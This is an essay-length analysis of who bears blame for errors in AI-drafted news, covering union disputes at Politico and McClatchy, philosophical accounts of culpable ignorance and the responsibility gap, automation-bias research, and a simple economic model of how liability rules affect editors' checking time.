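Journalists have tried to settle some questions of responsibility for AI errors through their employment contracts. Politico's union contract, ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice and negotiation before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect jobs. It also required AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. That year Politico used AI to post live summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its home page. It also offered paying subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports of about 500 words, with citations to its journalists' articles.

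In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both Politico products, the live summaries and the report tool, broke the contract. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the union's own summary, reports that nobody edited the live summaries, which were published outside the normal system, and that Politico left their factual errors uncorrected. The tool's reports contained "glaring errors" and misrepresented the journalism they cited. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, reports that journalists across the US were launching a campaign for AI safeguards at about the same time. After months of talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

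The arbitrator was interpreting one company's contract, so the ruling binds nobody else. But it applied to managers, whom newsroom discipline usually misses. They had launched the products, and there was no reporter to blame for a sentence in a live summary. The union could hold the managers to a promise they had signed, which may be why managers elsewhere are reluctant to sign one. The New York Times already requires human review under its own principles, but in negotiations in April 2026 its management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including one on human oversight, saying it needed flexibility as the technology changed. A company can change its own policy more easily than a union contract. McClatchy, which owns newspapers in nearly 30 American markets, took its public AI guidelines offline that same month.

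McClatchy was then in a dispute over its "content scaling agent", a tool based on Anthropic's Claude. An editor gives the tool a published story and picks up to five target audiences, and it produces new versions, such as a bulleted summary or an explainer designed to do well on Google. In one case it cut a 1,100-word story about a supermarket's weighing scales to 212 words. Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, told staff, "We need more stories and we need more inventory," according to TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'*.

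On 27 March, more than 30 members of the Sacramento Bee's union wrote to management to say they would withhold their bylines from these versions (TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*). The paper has 40 journalists, according to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026), so this was most of the newsroom. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," Ariane Lange, a reporter and the union's vice chair, told CJR. Lange interviews the families of people killed in traffic accidents, and now has to explain to them that a chatbot may turn their story into five key takeaways.

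The credit line on a McClatchy story depends on whether the newspaper has a union and on the terms of the union contract. At the Bee, the AI versions name the editor and add "produced with AI assistance". At the Miami Herald, the credit is "produced using AI based on original work by", followed by the reporter's name. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, uses "reporting by" with the reporter's name and adds a note about AI. Kathy Vetter, the company's chief of staff for local news, told staff that where a contract gave reporters no right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name".

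Vetter reasonably argued that the reporters had done the hard work and that it would be wrong to give the AI system their credit. Reporters at two other McClatchy papers reworked their AI drafts so heavily that they chose to sign them. Nelson gave a more commercial reason, that Google would treat reporters' names as a sign of authority. But a reporter can deserve credit for the reporting without having accepted the new text as their own. The Miami Herald's wording comes closest to separating the two.

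Reporters who withhold their bylines still have to check the AI versions of their stories. In April the Bee published an AI version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence confused the experiences of different women. The reporters on the original story had reviewed the AI version, as company policy requires, but missed the error. The paper removed the sentence without a correction, which CJR considered an apparent violation of McClatchy's own policy. Greg Farmer, an executive vice president, replied that "our journalists reviewed this article before publication and confirmed it was factual", and that an editor had changed a line that was unclear about which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to.

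The company chose the tool and the number of versions, but when a version contained errors, the company pointed to the reporters' review. CJR observes that checking these drafts was also new work, because the reporters had to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves. In late May, journalists at McClatchy papers in Washington and Idaho held a one-day strike whose demands included higher pay, limits on AI and time for serious reporting (OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026)).

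### Where did you get this?

The desk editor's question assumes that whoever wrote a sentence can say where it came from. Reporters whose work has gone through an AI system can explain their notes, but they may not know why a sentence in the new version differs from those notes. For the contractor story, the editor could still ask the AI system for the case number and look it up, without having to trust the system.

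Newsroom discipline also relies on contributors being afraid of losing their jobs. That fear still influences reporters, but it can't make them notice a paraphrase they have mistaken for a quotation, and it has little effect on the people who decide how much checking is done. A publisher can drop a freelancer in an afternoon at almost no cost, while hiring another editor means paying a salary every year.

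Quotation marks make AI errors especially hard to see. Editors take them to mean that somebody heard or read those exact words, so a plausible quotation from a trusted reporter attracts less suspicion than a plausible claim. Poilievre, for example, might well have called his former colleagues turncoats. Buscaglia's fake books were easier to spot, but only for someone looking for errors. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) quotes him as saying he couldn't believe he had missed something "so obvious".

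The pace of writing used to give newsrooms some protection, because a desk editor could keep up with a handful of reporters. McClatchy's tool and Quartz's output remove that limit, so someone has to set one deliberately. Reporters can refuse a byline, and unions at some papers can demand notice of a new tool, but the publisher usually decides how many stories each editor must approve.

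## Whether an editor who misses an AI error deserves blame

A newspaper can fire someone over an AI error without showing that the person deserved blame for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have acted with enough freedom and control (the control condition) and been aware of what they were doing and what might come of it (the knowledge condition).

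In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John controlled his finger but didn't know what the button did, so it seems wrong to blame him unless his ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he ignored a warning sign above the button. An editor who approves a false AI draft is nearly always ignorant in the same way, because hardly anyone knowingly prints an invented fraud suit. Whether the editor deserves blame therefore depends on whether they should have, and could have, found out that the draft was false.

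### A careless editor, a rushed editor and a careful editor

Suppose a careless editor has an hour for the contractor story, knows that the drafting tool sometimes invents cases, and can easily search the court's index. The draft reads well, so the editor approves it without searching. The editor didn't know that the suit was invented, but is still to blame, because he or she knew that nobody had looked it up and had full control over whether to check.

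The careless editor might truthfully say that the danger never came to mind. Some philosophers would accept this as an excuse in principle, because they think blame requires a conscious belief at the time of acting. Others reply with examples such as a babysitter who knows about a child's allergy, forgets it and serves the wrong food. Both the babysitter and the editor had the knowledge they needed and failed to use it. If only conscious beliefs counted, people could escape blame by not thinking about what they were doing.

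A rushed editor knows just as much but has nine minutes per story, roughly the allowance at Quartz. Nobody can verify a whole article in that time, so it would be unfair to blame this editor merely for leaving something unchecked. But nine minutes may be enough for one search, and an accusation of fraud against a named business is the obvious claim to check, so an editor who spent the time improving the second paragraph instead chose badly. If the editor looked up the riskiest claim in every story and missed an error in a sentence that seemed harmless, they did about as well as the job allowed.

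A careful editor searches the index and finds a fraud suit against a company with the contractor's name. The clerk confirms the entry, and the contractor doesn't return two calls. After publication, the entry turns out to concern a different company, and nobody has ever sued the contractor. The editor used the available means properly and had good grounds for the false belief, and so deserves no blame. The contractor is still entitled to an explanation and a correction, and the editor is the right person to ask for both.

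Complaints are a poor guide to which editors were careless. If two editors skip the same check and only one of their drafts contains an error, both behave equally badly, but readers will complain only about the draft with the error.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Even if the rushed editor could not have done better on the day, they may have made a mistake earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this reasoning "tracing". A person who lacks control or knowledge when acting can still be responsible if they had both at a suitable earlier time. The usual example is a drunk driver who may be unable to steer properly but could have refused the drinks earlier. For the editor, the earlier choice might be agreeing to approve 52 stories a day.

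Whether the editor's blame can be traced back to accepting the workload depends on what the editor knew at the time. A new editor may not have known how often the tool made things up. The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised this problem for tracing in general, arguing that in many cases where tracing seems plausible, the person did not meet the knowledge condition at the earlier time either. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2011), replies that the problem is much smaller once we look closely at what the condition requires. One way to reduce it is to require only general foresight. The editor needn't have foreseen this fraud suit, or any fraud suit, as long as he or she could foresee that unchecked drafts would eventually harm someone.

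By the third week, the editor has found two invented quotations and so has that foresight. An editor who then continues without telling anyone can be blamed for that choice, though how much depends on the alternatives. An editor who could easily ask for a smaller quota deserves more blame than one who would lose a visa along with the job. Tracing follows one person's history, so it can't shift the editor's blame to the manager who set the quota. The manager deserves blame for what he or she knew and decided.

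A stricter theory of tracing would excuse far more people. Its defenders argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. If the editor didn't know that skipping the tool's training session was wrong, that ignorance must itself result from a still earlier act the editor knew was wrong, and so on. Such an act can rarely be found, because most careless editors never decide to do their jobs badly, so on this theory most of them are blameless.

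Few philosophers accept the result, and they reject the theory at different points. Alexander Guerrero argues that awareness of a possible wrong can be enough for blame, since people ought to hold back when they might be doing serious harm. William FitzPatrick would blame someone whose ignorance comes from laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity, even if they never noticed those faults in themselves. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that the strict theory defines control too narrowly. Accounts like Rudy's focus on whether the person was able to know better. In *Tracing the Epistemic Condition*, Matt King asks whether we could do without tracing and call the person reckless or negligent instead. King's suggestion is attractive for cases involving editors because it keeps attention on the approval. We can see that the careless editor took an unreasonable risk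 at 11.50 that morning without examining the rest of their career.

### The responsibility gap

Some writers think AI errors can leave nobody to blame at all. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the argument about machines that learn from data, well before chatbots. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
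2. Somebody normally has that control over a machine. The operator is responsible when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote, and may change them during use, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often no human can supervise it, because it is too fast, has information the human lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
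5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
6. So these machines will do some harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the lift's learning method makes some errors unavoidable.

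An AI draft differs from the lift because an editor can inspect it before publication. The editor only has to read the draft and look up the claims that matter, not predict what a language model will write. In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias dismisses human checking because the system was meant for places without a pathologist, and if every machine could have an expert to control it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." That doesn't follow for text, because if writing a story takes two hours and checking a draft takes 30 minutes, a newspaper can employ the checker and still save time.

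Another problem with Premise 4 is that a publisher can control the cost of checking by publishing fewer stories. If it can't afford to check 52 stories, it can publish 20. If it prints all 52 anyway, it has knowingly chosen to let errors through.

Matthias would object that knowing a machine's error rate doesn't guarantee against a particular error, and he says that such statistics don't answer the question of responsibility. But we often blame people for taking known risks, even when they can't predict the particular harm. We blame a driver who regularly runs red lights when he causes a crash, even though he couldn't predict which light would lead to it.

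Sometimes the correct verdict is that nobody is to blame. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and society bears the cost. The careful editor's case may be a similar accident, and liability rules like Sweden's can still determine who pays the contractor.

The argument is strongest for output that nobody reads before publication, such as a newsroom chatbot's answers. Even then, someone decided to launch the chatbot, and Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a system without disclosing its dangers.

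### Many hands and the nearest human

A bigger difficulty in most newsrooms is that too many people are involved to assign blame easily. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

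Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses common excuses in organisations, which would be familiar in a newsroom. An editor may say that someone else would have approved the story anyway. If that excuses one editor, it excuses every replacement too, and nobody is responsible for approving anything. A managing editor may say they didn't know about the particular error. Thompson answers that executives are still responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to hurry.

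A rushed editor may plead, "I had no choice." Thompson takes this to mean that the person didn't choose the options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a decision, and we can judge it once we know the alternatives. The editor could perhaps have held the contractor story for a day and let a piece about dog breeds through.

Thompson also advises describing the failure precisely. "Who is responsible for AI errors at this newspaper?" may have no good answer, but "Who decided that nobody would look up lawsuits?" probably does. Where the individual faults still seem too small for the harm, he would put named people in charge of watching for defects in the organisation and getting them fixed, so that there is someone to blame next time if they neglect that job. They need enough independence to criticise the organisation and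 enough inside knowledge to understand it, and Thompson admits that these requirements are in tension. For example, a newspaper's AI editor who reports to the person who set the quota will know what is wrong but will find it hard to say so.

Without a careful investigation, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even though they may have had little control over the technology.

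Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over at once. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and when someone lowered the nose, the stall warning came back on. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. American headlines focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised a problem with the sensors and begun replacing them.

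Elish's complaint is that "human error" in such reports means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's. Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, and at Three Mile Island they plainly made the accident worse. The operator again seemed to be getting the blame after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when early coverage quickly focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators then reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's emergency braking had been switched off. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

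The idea is easy to overuse, since it can excuse anyone who works with a machine. The careless editor, who had an hour and a court index, is not a crumple zone. The rushed editor would be one if the newspaper announced that a human had reviewed the story but didn't mention that the editor had only nine minutes. Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. By the time the press reported it, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the software. Editors' mistakes, by contrast, usually become public within days, long before anyone has examined how the newsroom divided the work.

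### Claims that nobody can defend

An editor can take all the blame for a story and still be unable to say why anyone believed it. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) addresses this failure, calling a judgment "unowned" when AI has shaped it and it enters work that matters, but no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. The fraud suit is an example if the newspaper prints it and neither the reporter, the editor nor the desk can later say where it came from.

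Ye's main case is peer review. A reviewer who uses AI to polish their own opinion can still defend it, but one who submits a model's objections without being able to assess them can't, even if every objection is right. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML allowed some reviewers limited help from AI and banned it for others. It used hidden prompts to find reviewers who appeared to have broken the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions connected with them. Ye objects that detecting AI use this way doesn't show which judgments a reviewer delegated, or whether the reviewer could have explained them.

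An editor who reads a draft before approving it may still not have made its judgments their own. In *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, a review of research on collaborative writing, Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) argue that people who use AI still plan and review but delegate the writing. Writers normally think while they compose, so they lose their connection with the content when they hand over the composing. They cite a study in which students who had written essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them, and many could not recall their topic a few weeks later. The review doesn't test whether such writers miss more errors, but it suggests why an editor may have read the sentence about the fraud suit and still have nothing to say about it.

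Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions that someone must be able to explain, endorse and correct. In journalism, these might include how a story frames the facts and interprets its sources. This is more useful than logging every prompt, because a log can't show whether anybody had a reason to believe the claim about the lawsuit. But a rushed editor can tick a box marked "I understand and endorse this" in two seconds, accepting blame without gaining any time to check. Whoever signs off would need to name the evidence, which for the contractor story means writing down a case number from the court's own index.

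### Is there only so much blame to go round?

Suppose the managing editor knew that 52 stories a day left no time for checks. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that a person's moral responsibility depends on their own conduct, knowledge and control, so the managing editor's guilt wouldn't automatically reduce the editor's. People often reason instead as if each harm came with a fixed amount of blame to divide. Damages do work roughly like that, because a contractor who has lost $100,000 shouldn't collect it twice.

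Zimmerman seems right, in the cases that matter most here, that an editor deserves no less blame because others are also at fault. Suppose a newspaper assigns two editors to look up every lawsuit in a story and gives both plenty of time, but both skip the check. Either could have stopped the story alone. If they split a fixed amount of blame, each would deserve half of what a single careless editor deserves. With ten careless editors, each would deserve a tenth, so a newspaper could make every editor nearly blameless by hiring more careless ones.

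When a harm needs several causes, each person involved has arguably caused only part of it, so each might be less responsible for the outcome than someone who caused it alone. That may be true of the printed falsehood, which needed both a system that invented the lawsuit and an editor who missed the error. But it doesn't make skipping the check any less careless. And if the harm required both editors to fail, either could have prevented all of it.

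Other people's faults can still reduce the editor's blame by changing what the editor knew or could do. In the earlier version of the story, the managing editor lied to the editor, saying that a colleague had checked every case, which gave the editor a good reason to approve the draft. An impossible quota can also reduce the editor's blame by leaving too little time to check. But if the managing editor chose a bad tool and gave the editor an hour to check its work, the editor is entirely to blame for skipping the check, even though the managing editor is at fault for choosing the tool.

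So the editor and the publisher can each be fully to blame for the same false story. The vendor could also be fully to blame if it sold the system as reliable for court reporting while knowing that it regularly invented cases. A vendor that gave honest warnings and never saw the draft had much less control over what the newspaper printed. It may deserve criticism for a poor product, but that is a different failing from publishing an unchecked accusation.

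### How often people catch the errors

All of this assumes that a person who tries to catch an error usually can. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already approve AI drafts of letters and notes. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, a few of which contained planted errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, even though they were reviewing short texts in their own field.

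Suppose 3 in every 100 AI news drafts contain a serious false claim, and editors miss 3 in every 100 of those claims. A site that published 52 stories a day would print about one such claim every three weeks, even though a human had approved every story.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described treatment nobody had given, including a splint. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false description, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. But one error and six doctors are too few to establish a detection rate.

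*For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are often wrong words, which can make a sentence look odd. A lawsuit invented by a language model looks like any other lawsuit, so editors probably shouldn't expect the same success in catching it.

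The drafts contain enough errors for this to matter. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes. Of these, 11.5% contained hallucinations, 18% had omissions, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. Clinicians typically changed 9% of the text, but that figure doesn't show whether they corrected the errors.

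There is less experimental evidence from newsrooms. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) studied journalists who used AI to turn material into videos and found that even professionals filmed scripts without fixing made-up phrases in them. This surprised the researchers because the journalists were the experts and the AI was supposed to be helping them.

Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking "automation bias". *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept something false from the machine, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice what it missed. Printing the invented suit is an error of commission. If the suit had been real but a judge had dismissed it, failing to notice that the draft left out the dismissal would be an error of omission. *For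 the record* suggests that errors of omission are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

### What time, expertise and sources change

Experience only partly protects a reviewer from missing AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists were reading images, not text, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, a high rate for a working product. Still, a newspaper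 can't assume that putting its best editor in charge of checking solves the problem.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and can increase their trust in wrong answers. An editor who asks the drafting tool to explain the fraud suit might therefore become more convinced by it, so asking only for the case number is safer.

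In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI drafts and had another AI model review them with different limits on source lookups. The model reviewed 25 faulty drafts at each limit. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. With one lookup, it picked the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have. The experiment did not test people, who might notice some errors from their own knowledge. But an editor who has never heard of the contractor is in much the same position as a reviewer with no lookups, however carefully he or she reads.

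Trust affects effort as well. When the researchers told the AI reviewer that 3% of the material was faulty, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Dell'Acqua found something similar in people in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), where 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs. Recruiters with a better AI system were less accurate than those with a worse one, apparently because they put in less effort and relied on it more. The experiment predates today's chatbots, but better models may make the problem harder, because each accurate draft an editor approves can teach them not to check the next one.

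Telling people that they will have to justify their work can reduce the errors they make when using automated aids. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants carry out simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The study is old, and its aid gave simple prompts, whereas a chatbot writes paragraphs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Asking editors to justify their approvals may therefore be worthwhile even if they were not at fault for an earlier missed error, provided they have time to check the work.

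These findings support blaming editors more for some mistakes than for others. Skitka and colleagues attributed errors of omission to failing vigilance, and it seems harsh to blame an editor much for losing concentration on the fortieth draft of the day. But skipping a search of the court index is usually a decision, and it is a weak excuse that many people would make the same one. The evidence is more damaging for the publisher, because a managing editor who has read about the doctors can no longer claim to believe that a quick human read-through will catch errors the AI invents.

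### Whom the public blames

Experiments on public blame partly support Elish, whose own evidence comes from press coverage of a few famous accidents. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one made the error that killed a pedestrian, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. When an editor misses a false claim in an AI draft, both the AI and the editor have likewise made errors. Nyilasy and colleagues' studies of mishandled bank loans had similar results.

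Sometimes people shift part of the blame to the AI. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung had people converse through a messaging app, with or without replies suggested by AI. When a conversation with suggested replies went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person. But they had just been talking to the person they were judging, and little was at stake. The contractor would probably be less forgiving of an editor he or she has never met.

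How researchers ask the question can also affect the answer. If participants must divide 100% of the blame among the editor, the publisher and the AI system, blaming the AI leaves less for the other two. The total is fixed, an assumption Zimmerman rejected. Separate ratings let people blame both the editor and the publisher fully. A good test for the contractor story would use separate ratings, keep the false sentence the same, and tell some participants that the editor had an hour and others nine minutes. If both groups blamed the editor equally, the public would be ignoring how much control the editor had, as Elish fears.

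## How liability changes the effort spent on checking

Being held responsible for mistakes can make people more careful. But checking takes time, and an editor who is liable for only part of the harm has a reason to stop checking early. A small model can show how early, and what changes when the AI tool improves or several people share the penalty.

### One editor and one draft

An editor spends t minutes checking a draft, and each minute costs w. The draft contains a harmful error with chance p. Checking misses the error with chance exp(−kt), so a higher k means faster checking. A printed error does harm H. With chance d, somebody traces the error and penalises it, and the editor then bears a share s of the harm. The editor's expected cost is

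wt + p·exp(−kt)·d·s·H

The first term is the cost of the time and the second is the expected penalty. Another minute is worth spending as long as it cuts the expected penalty by more than w. The editor stops when the two are equal, which gives

t = (1/k)·ln(k·p·d·s·H / w)

If the ratio in brackets is 1 or less, the editor doesn't check at all. Society bears the full harm whether or not anyone traces it, so the best checking time for society is the one an editor would choose if d·s were 1.

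All the figures used with this model are invented. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error that would do $40,000 of harm. An editor's time costs $1 a minute, and k is 0.2, so each minute of checking catches about 18% of the remaining errors. The best checking time is then 30 minutes, after which one draft in 8,000 still contains a harmful error. If the chance of tracing an error is one in five, and the editor then bears half the harm, the editor checks for only 18 minutes and ten times as many errors survive. That saves less than $12 of the editor's time but raises the expected harm per draft from $5 to $50.

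The model overstates how well editors find errors. In it, they miss only one error in 400 after 30 minutes, a far smaller share than the doctors missed in Biro's simulation. *Counting the Bandages*, which analyses nearly the same model, shows that the simple formula fails if errors become easier or harder to find as checking goes on. Even then, expecting a smaller loss never leads a checker to check for longer.

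### When the tool improves

If the vendor improves the tool so that only 0.05% of drafts contain a harmful error, seven minutes of checking is still worthwhile. But an editor who expects to pay for a tenth of the harm stops checking, and one draft in 2,000 goes out with an error instead of one in 8,000.

Before that point, a more accurate tool doesn't reduce the number of printed errors, because editors respond by checking less and the two effects cancel exactly. The share of drafts that still contain an error after checking is w/(k·d·s·H), which doesn't depend on p. With the weak penalty, one draft in 800 goes out with an error whether the tool gets 5% of drafts wrong or 1%. The better tool does save editors time, about 11.5 minutes a draft for every tenfold fall in the error rate.

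Overrating the tool has the same effect as a weak penalty, because the editor's checking time depends only on the product of p, d, s and H. An editor who would pay for all the harm, but believes the tool fails in 0.5% of drafts when it fails in 5%, also stops after 18 minutes. Raising the penalty could correct this, but so could telling editors the true error rate, which is much easier.

### A quota of nine minutes

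A quota of 52 articles a day leaves about nine minutes for each. The table compares that with the times worked out above.

| Drafts with a harmful error | Checking time | Drafts printed with the error | Time plus expected harm per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 minutes (best for society) | 1 in 8,000 | $35 |
| 5% | 18 minutes (editor's choice, weak penalty) | 1 in 800 | $68 |
| 5% | 9 minutes (quota) | 1 in 120 | $340 |
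| 0.05% | 7 minutes (best for society) | 1 in 8,000 | $12 |
| 0.05% | none (editor's choice, weak penalty) | 1 in 2,000 | $20 |
| 0.05% | 9 minutes (quota) | 1 in 12,000 | $12 |

With the worse tool, an outlet that publishes as much as Quartz would print about three harmful errors a week. Fining the editor more would not increase the time spent checking, because the editor already wants 18 minutes for checking and has only nine. To have an effect, the penalty has to fall on whoever sets the quota. A publisher would choose nine minutes if it expected to pay for about 1.5% of the harm its articles caused.

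With the better tool, nine minutes is slightly more time than checking is worth. Whether a quota of 52 is careless therefore depends on how often the drafts are wrong, and a publisher that sets the quota without finding out has no basis for it.

### Dividing the harm

Jurors may assign part of the fault to the AI system, as some participants did in the mock-jury experiment. An AI system has no money, so nobody pays its share, and a verdict doesn't make it check harder. If a jury blames the software for a quarter of the contractor's $40,000 loss, and the court reduces the award to match, the contractor collects $30,000. An editor who expects such verdicts acts as if the harm were a quarter smaller, and a third more errors survive. The vendor, unlike the AI system, can pay a share assigned to it and can improve the tool.

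Splitting liability for harm weakens each person's incentive to check the work, even when everyone can pay their share. Economists call this moral hazard in teams, after Holmstrom's 1982 paper of that name. When people produce something together and nobody can see how hard each one worked, each bears the full burden of their own effort but gets only a share of the benefit.

If ten editors share responsibility for a draft, each might pay only a tenth of any harm, even if every error is discovered. Each will add a minute of checking only if it saves them a dollar, so that minute must prevent $10 of harm. They stop after 18 minutes in total, which is less than two minutes each if they divide the work evenly. A single editor who paid for all the harm would have spent 30 minutes. Each of the ten would also prefer that the other nine do the checking.

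To restore the full 30 minutes, each editor would have to face the whole $40,000, so that a single error cost the team $400,000. The shares then add up to ten times the harm, and somebody outside the team has to take the surplus. Holmstrom gave this job to a principal who administers payments that don't balance, and suggested that firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships for this reason. (Holmstrom's "principal" is the boss who designs the contract, not the party whose position a text expresses.)

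This works for editors who don't mind risk, but a one-in-8,000 chance of owing $40,000 on every draft would worry most people. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmstrom's contract does not generally produce the right effort when people dislike risk. A "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one person when the result is bad, works in a wider range of cases than any other contract whose payments balance, but a newsroom seems unlikely to adopt it.

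A newspaper has simpler options. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) lists monitoring among the ways around Holmstrom's result. A newspaper can record who searched the court's index and penalise the person who didn't. It can also put one person in charge of the draft, as Swedish press law does for a whole newspaper. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem. In the model, it does so at once if that person has the 30 minutes to check.

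### Four liability rules

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for every harmful error, however careful the checking was. An editor will check for 30 minutes if they expect to pay in full, and for less time if the expected penalty is any lower.

Under a negligence rule, an editor who meets the standard of care pays no damages. If courts set the standard at 30 minutes of checking, meeting it costs $30. An editor who expects to pay only a tenth of the harm will check for just 18 minutes, because that time and the small expected penalty cost about $23 in total. Once the editor expects to pay more than about 37% of the harm, meeting the standard is cheaper. Under strict liability, an editor who expected to pay 37% would check for only 25 minutes. Negligence therefore leads to more checking when enforcement is moderately weak, because an editor who falls even slightly short of the standard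 faces the whole penalty.

A negligence rule also requires the court to know how much checking was worthwhile and how much the editor did. This is fairly easy for the contractor story, because searching the court's index takes a few minutes and avoiding a 5% chance of $40,000 in harm is worth $2,000. For a subtle mistake in a summary of drug research, a judge might struggle to say what a careful editor would have done. A publisher that meets the standard also has no reason to consider the remaining errors when it decides how many stories to run, whereas under strict liability it has to pay for the harm they cause.

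Employer liability puts the cost of an editor's carelessness on the publisher, which sets the quota and can usually afford to pay. The publisher then has to get its editors to check the AI's output. This becomes harder as the tool improves, because when errors are rare, an editor who approves everything unread will nearly always look as good as one who checks. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

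Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If an employer can reward people but not penalize them, and bases the reward only on whether the finished work is right, the payment needed to keep them checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. In the newsroom model, an editor will check for seven minutes if $400 depends on each error when 5% of drafts are faulty, but the amount rises to $40,000 when 0.05% are faulty. No editor could pay that as a fine, and if the newspaper offered it as a bonus for error-free articles, it would owe the bonus on nearly every draft.

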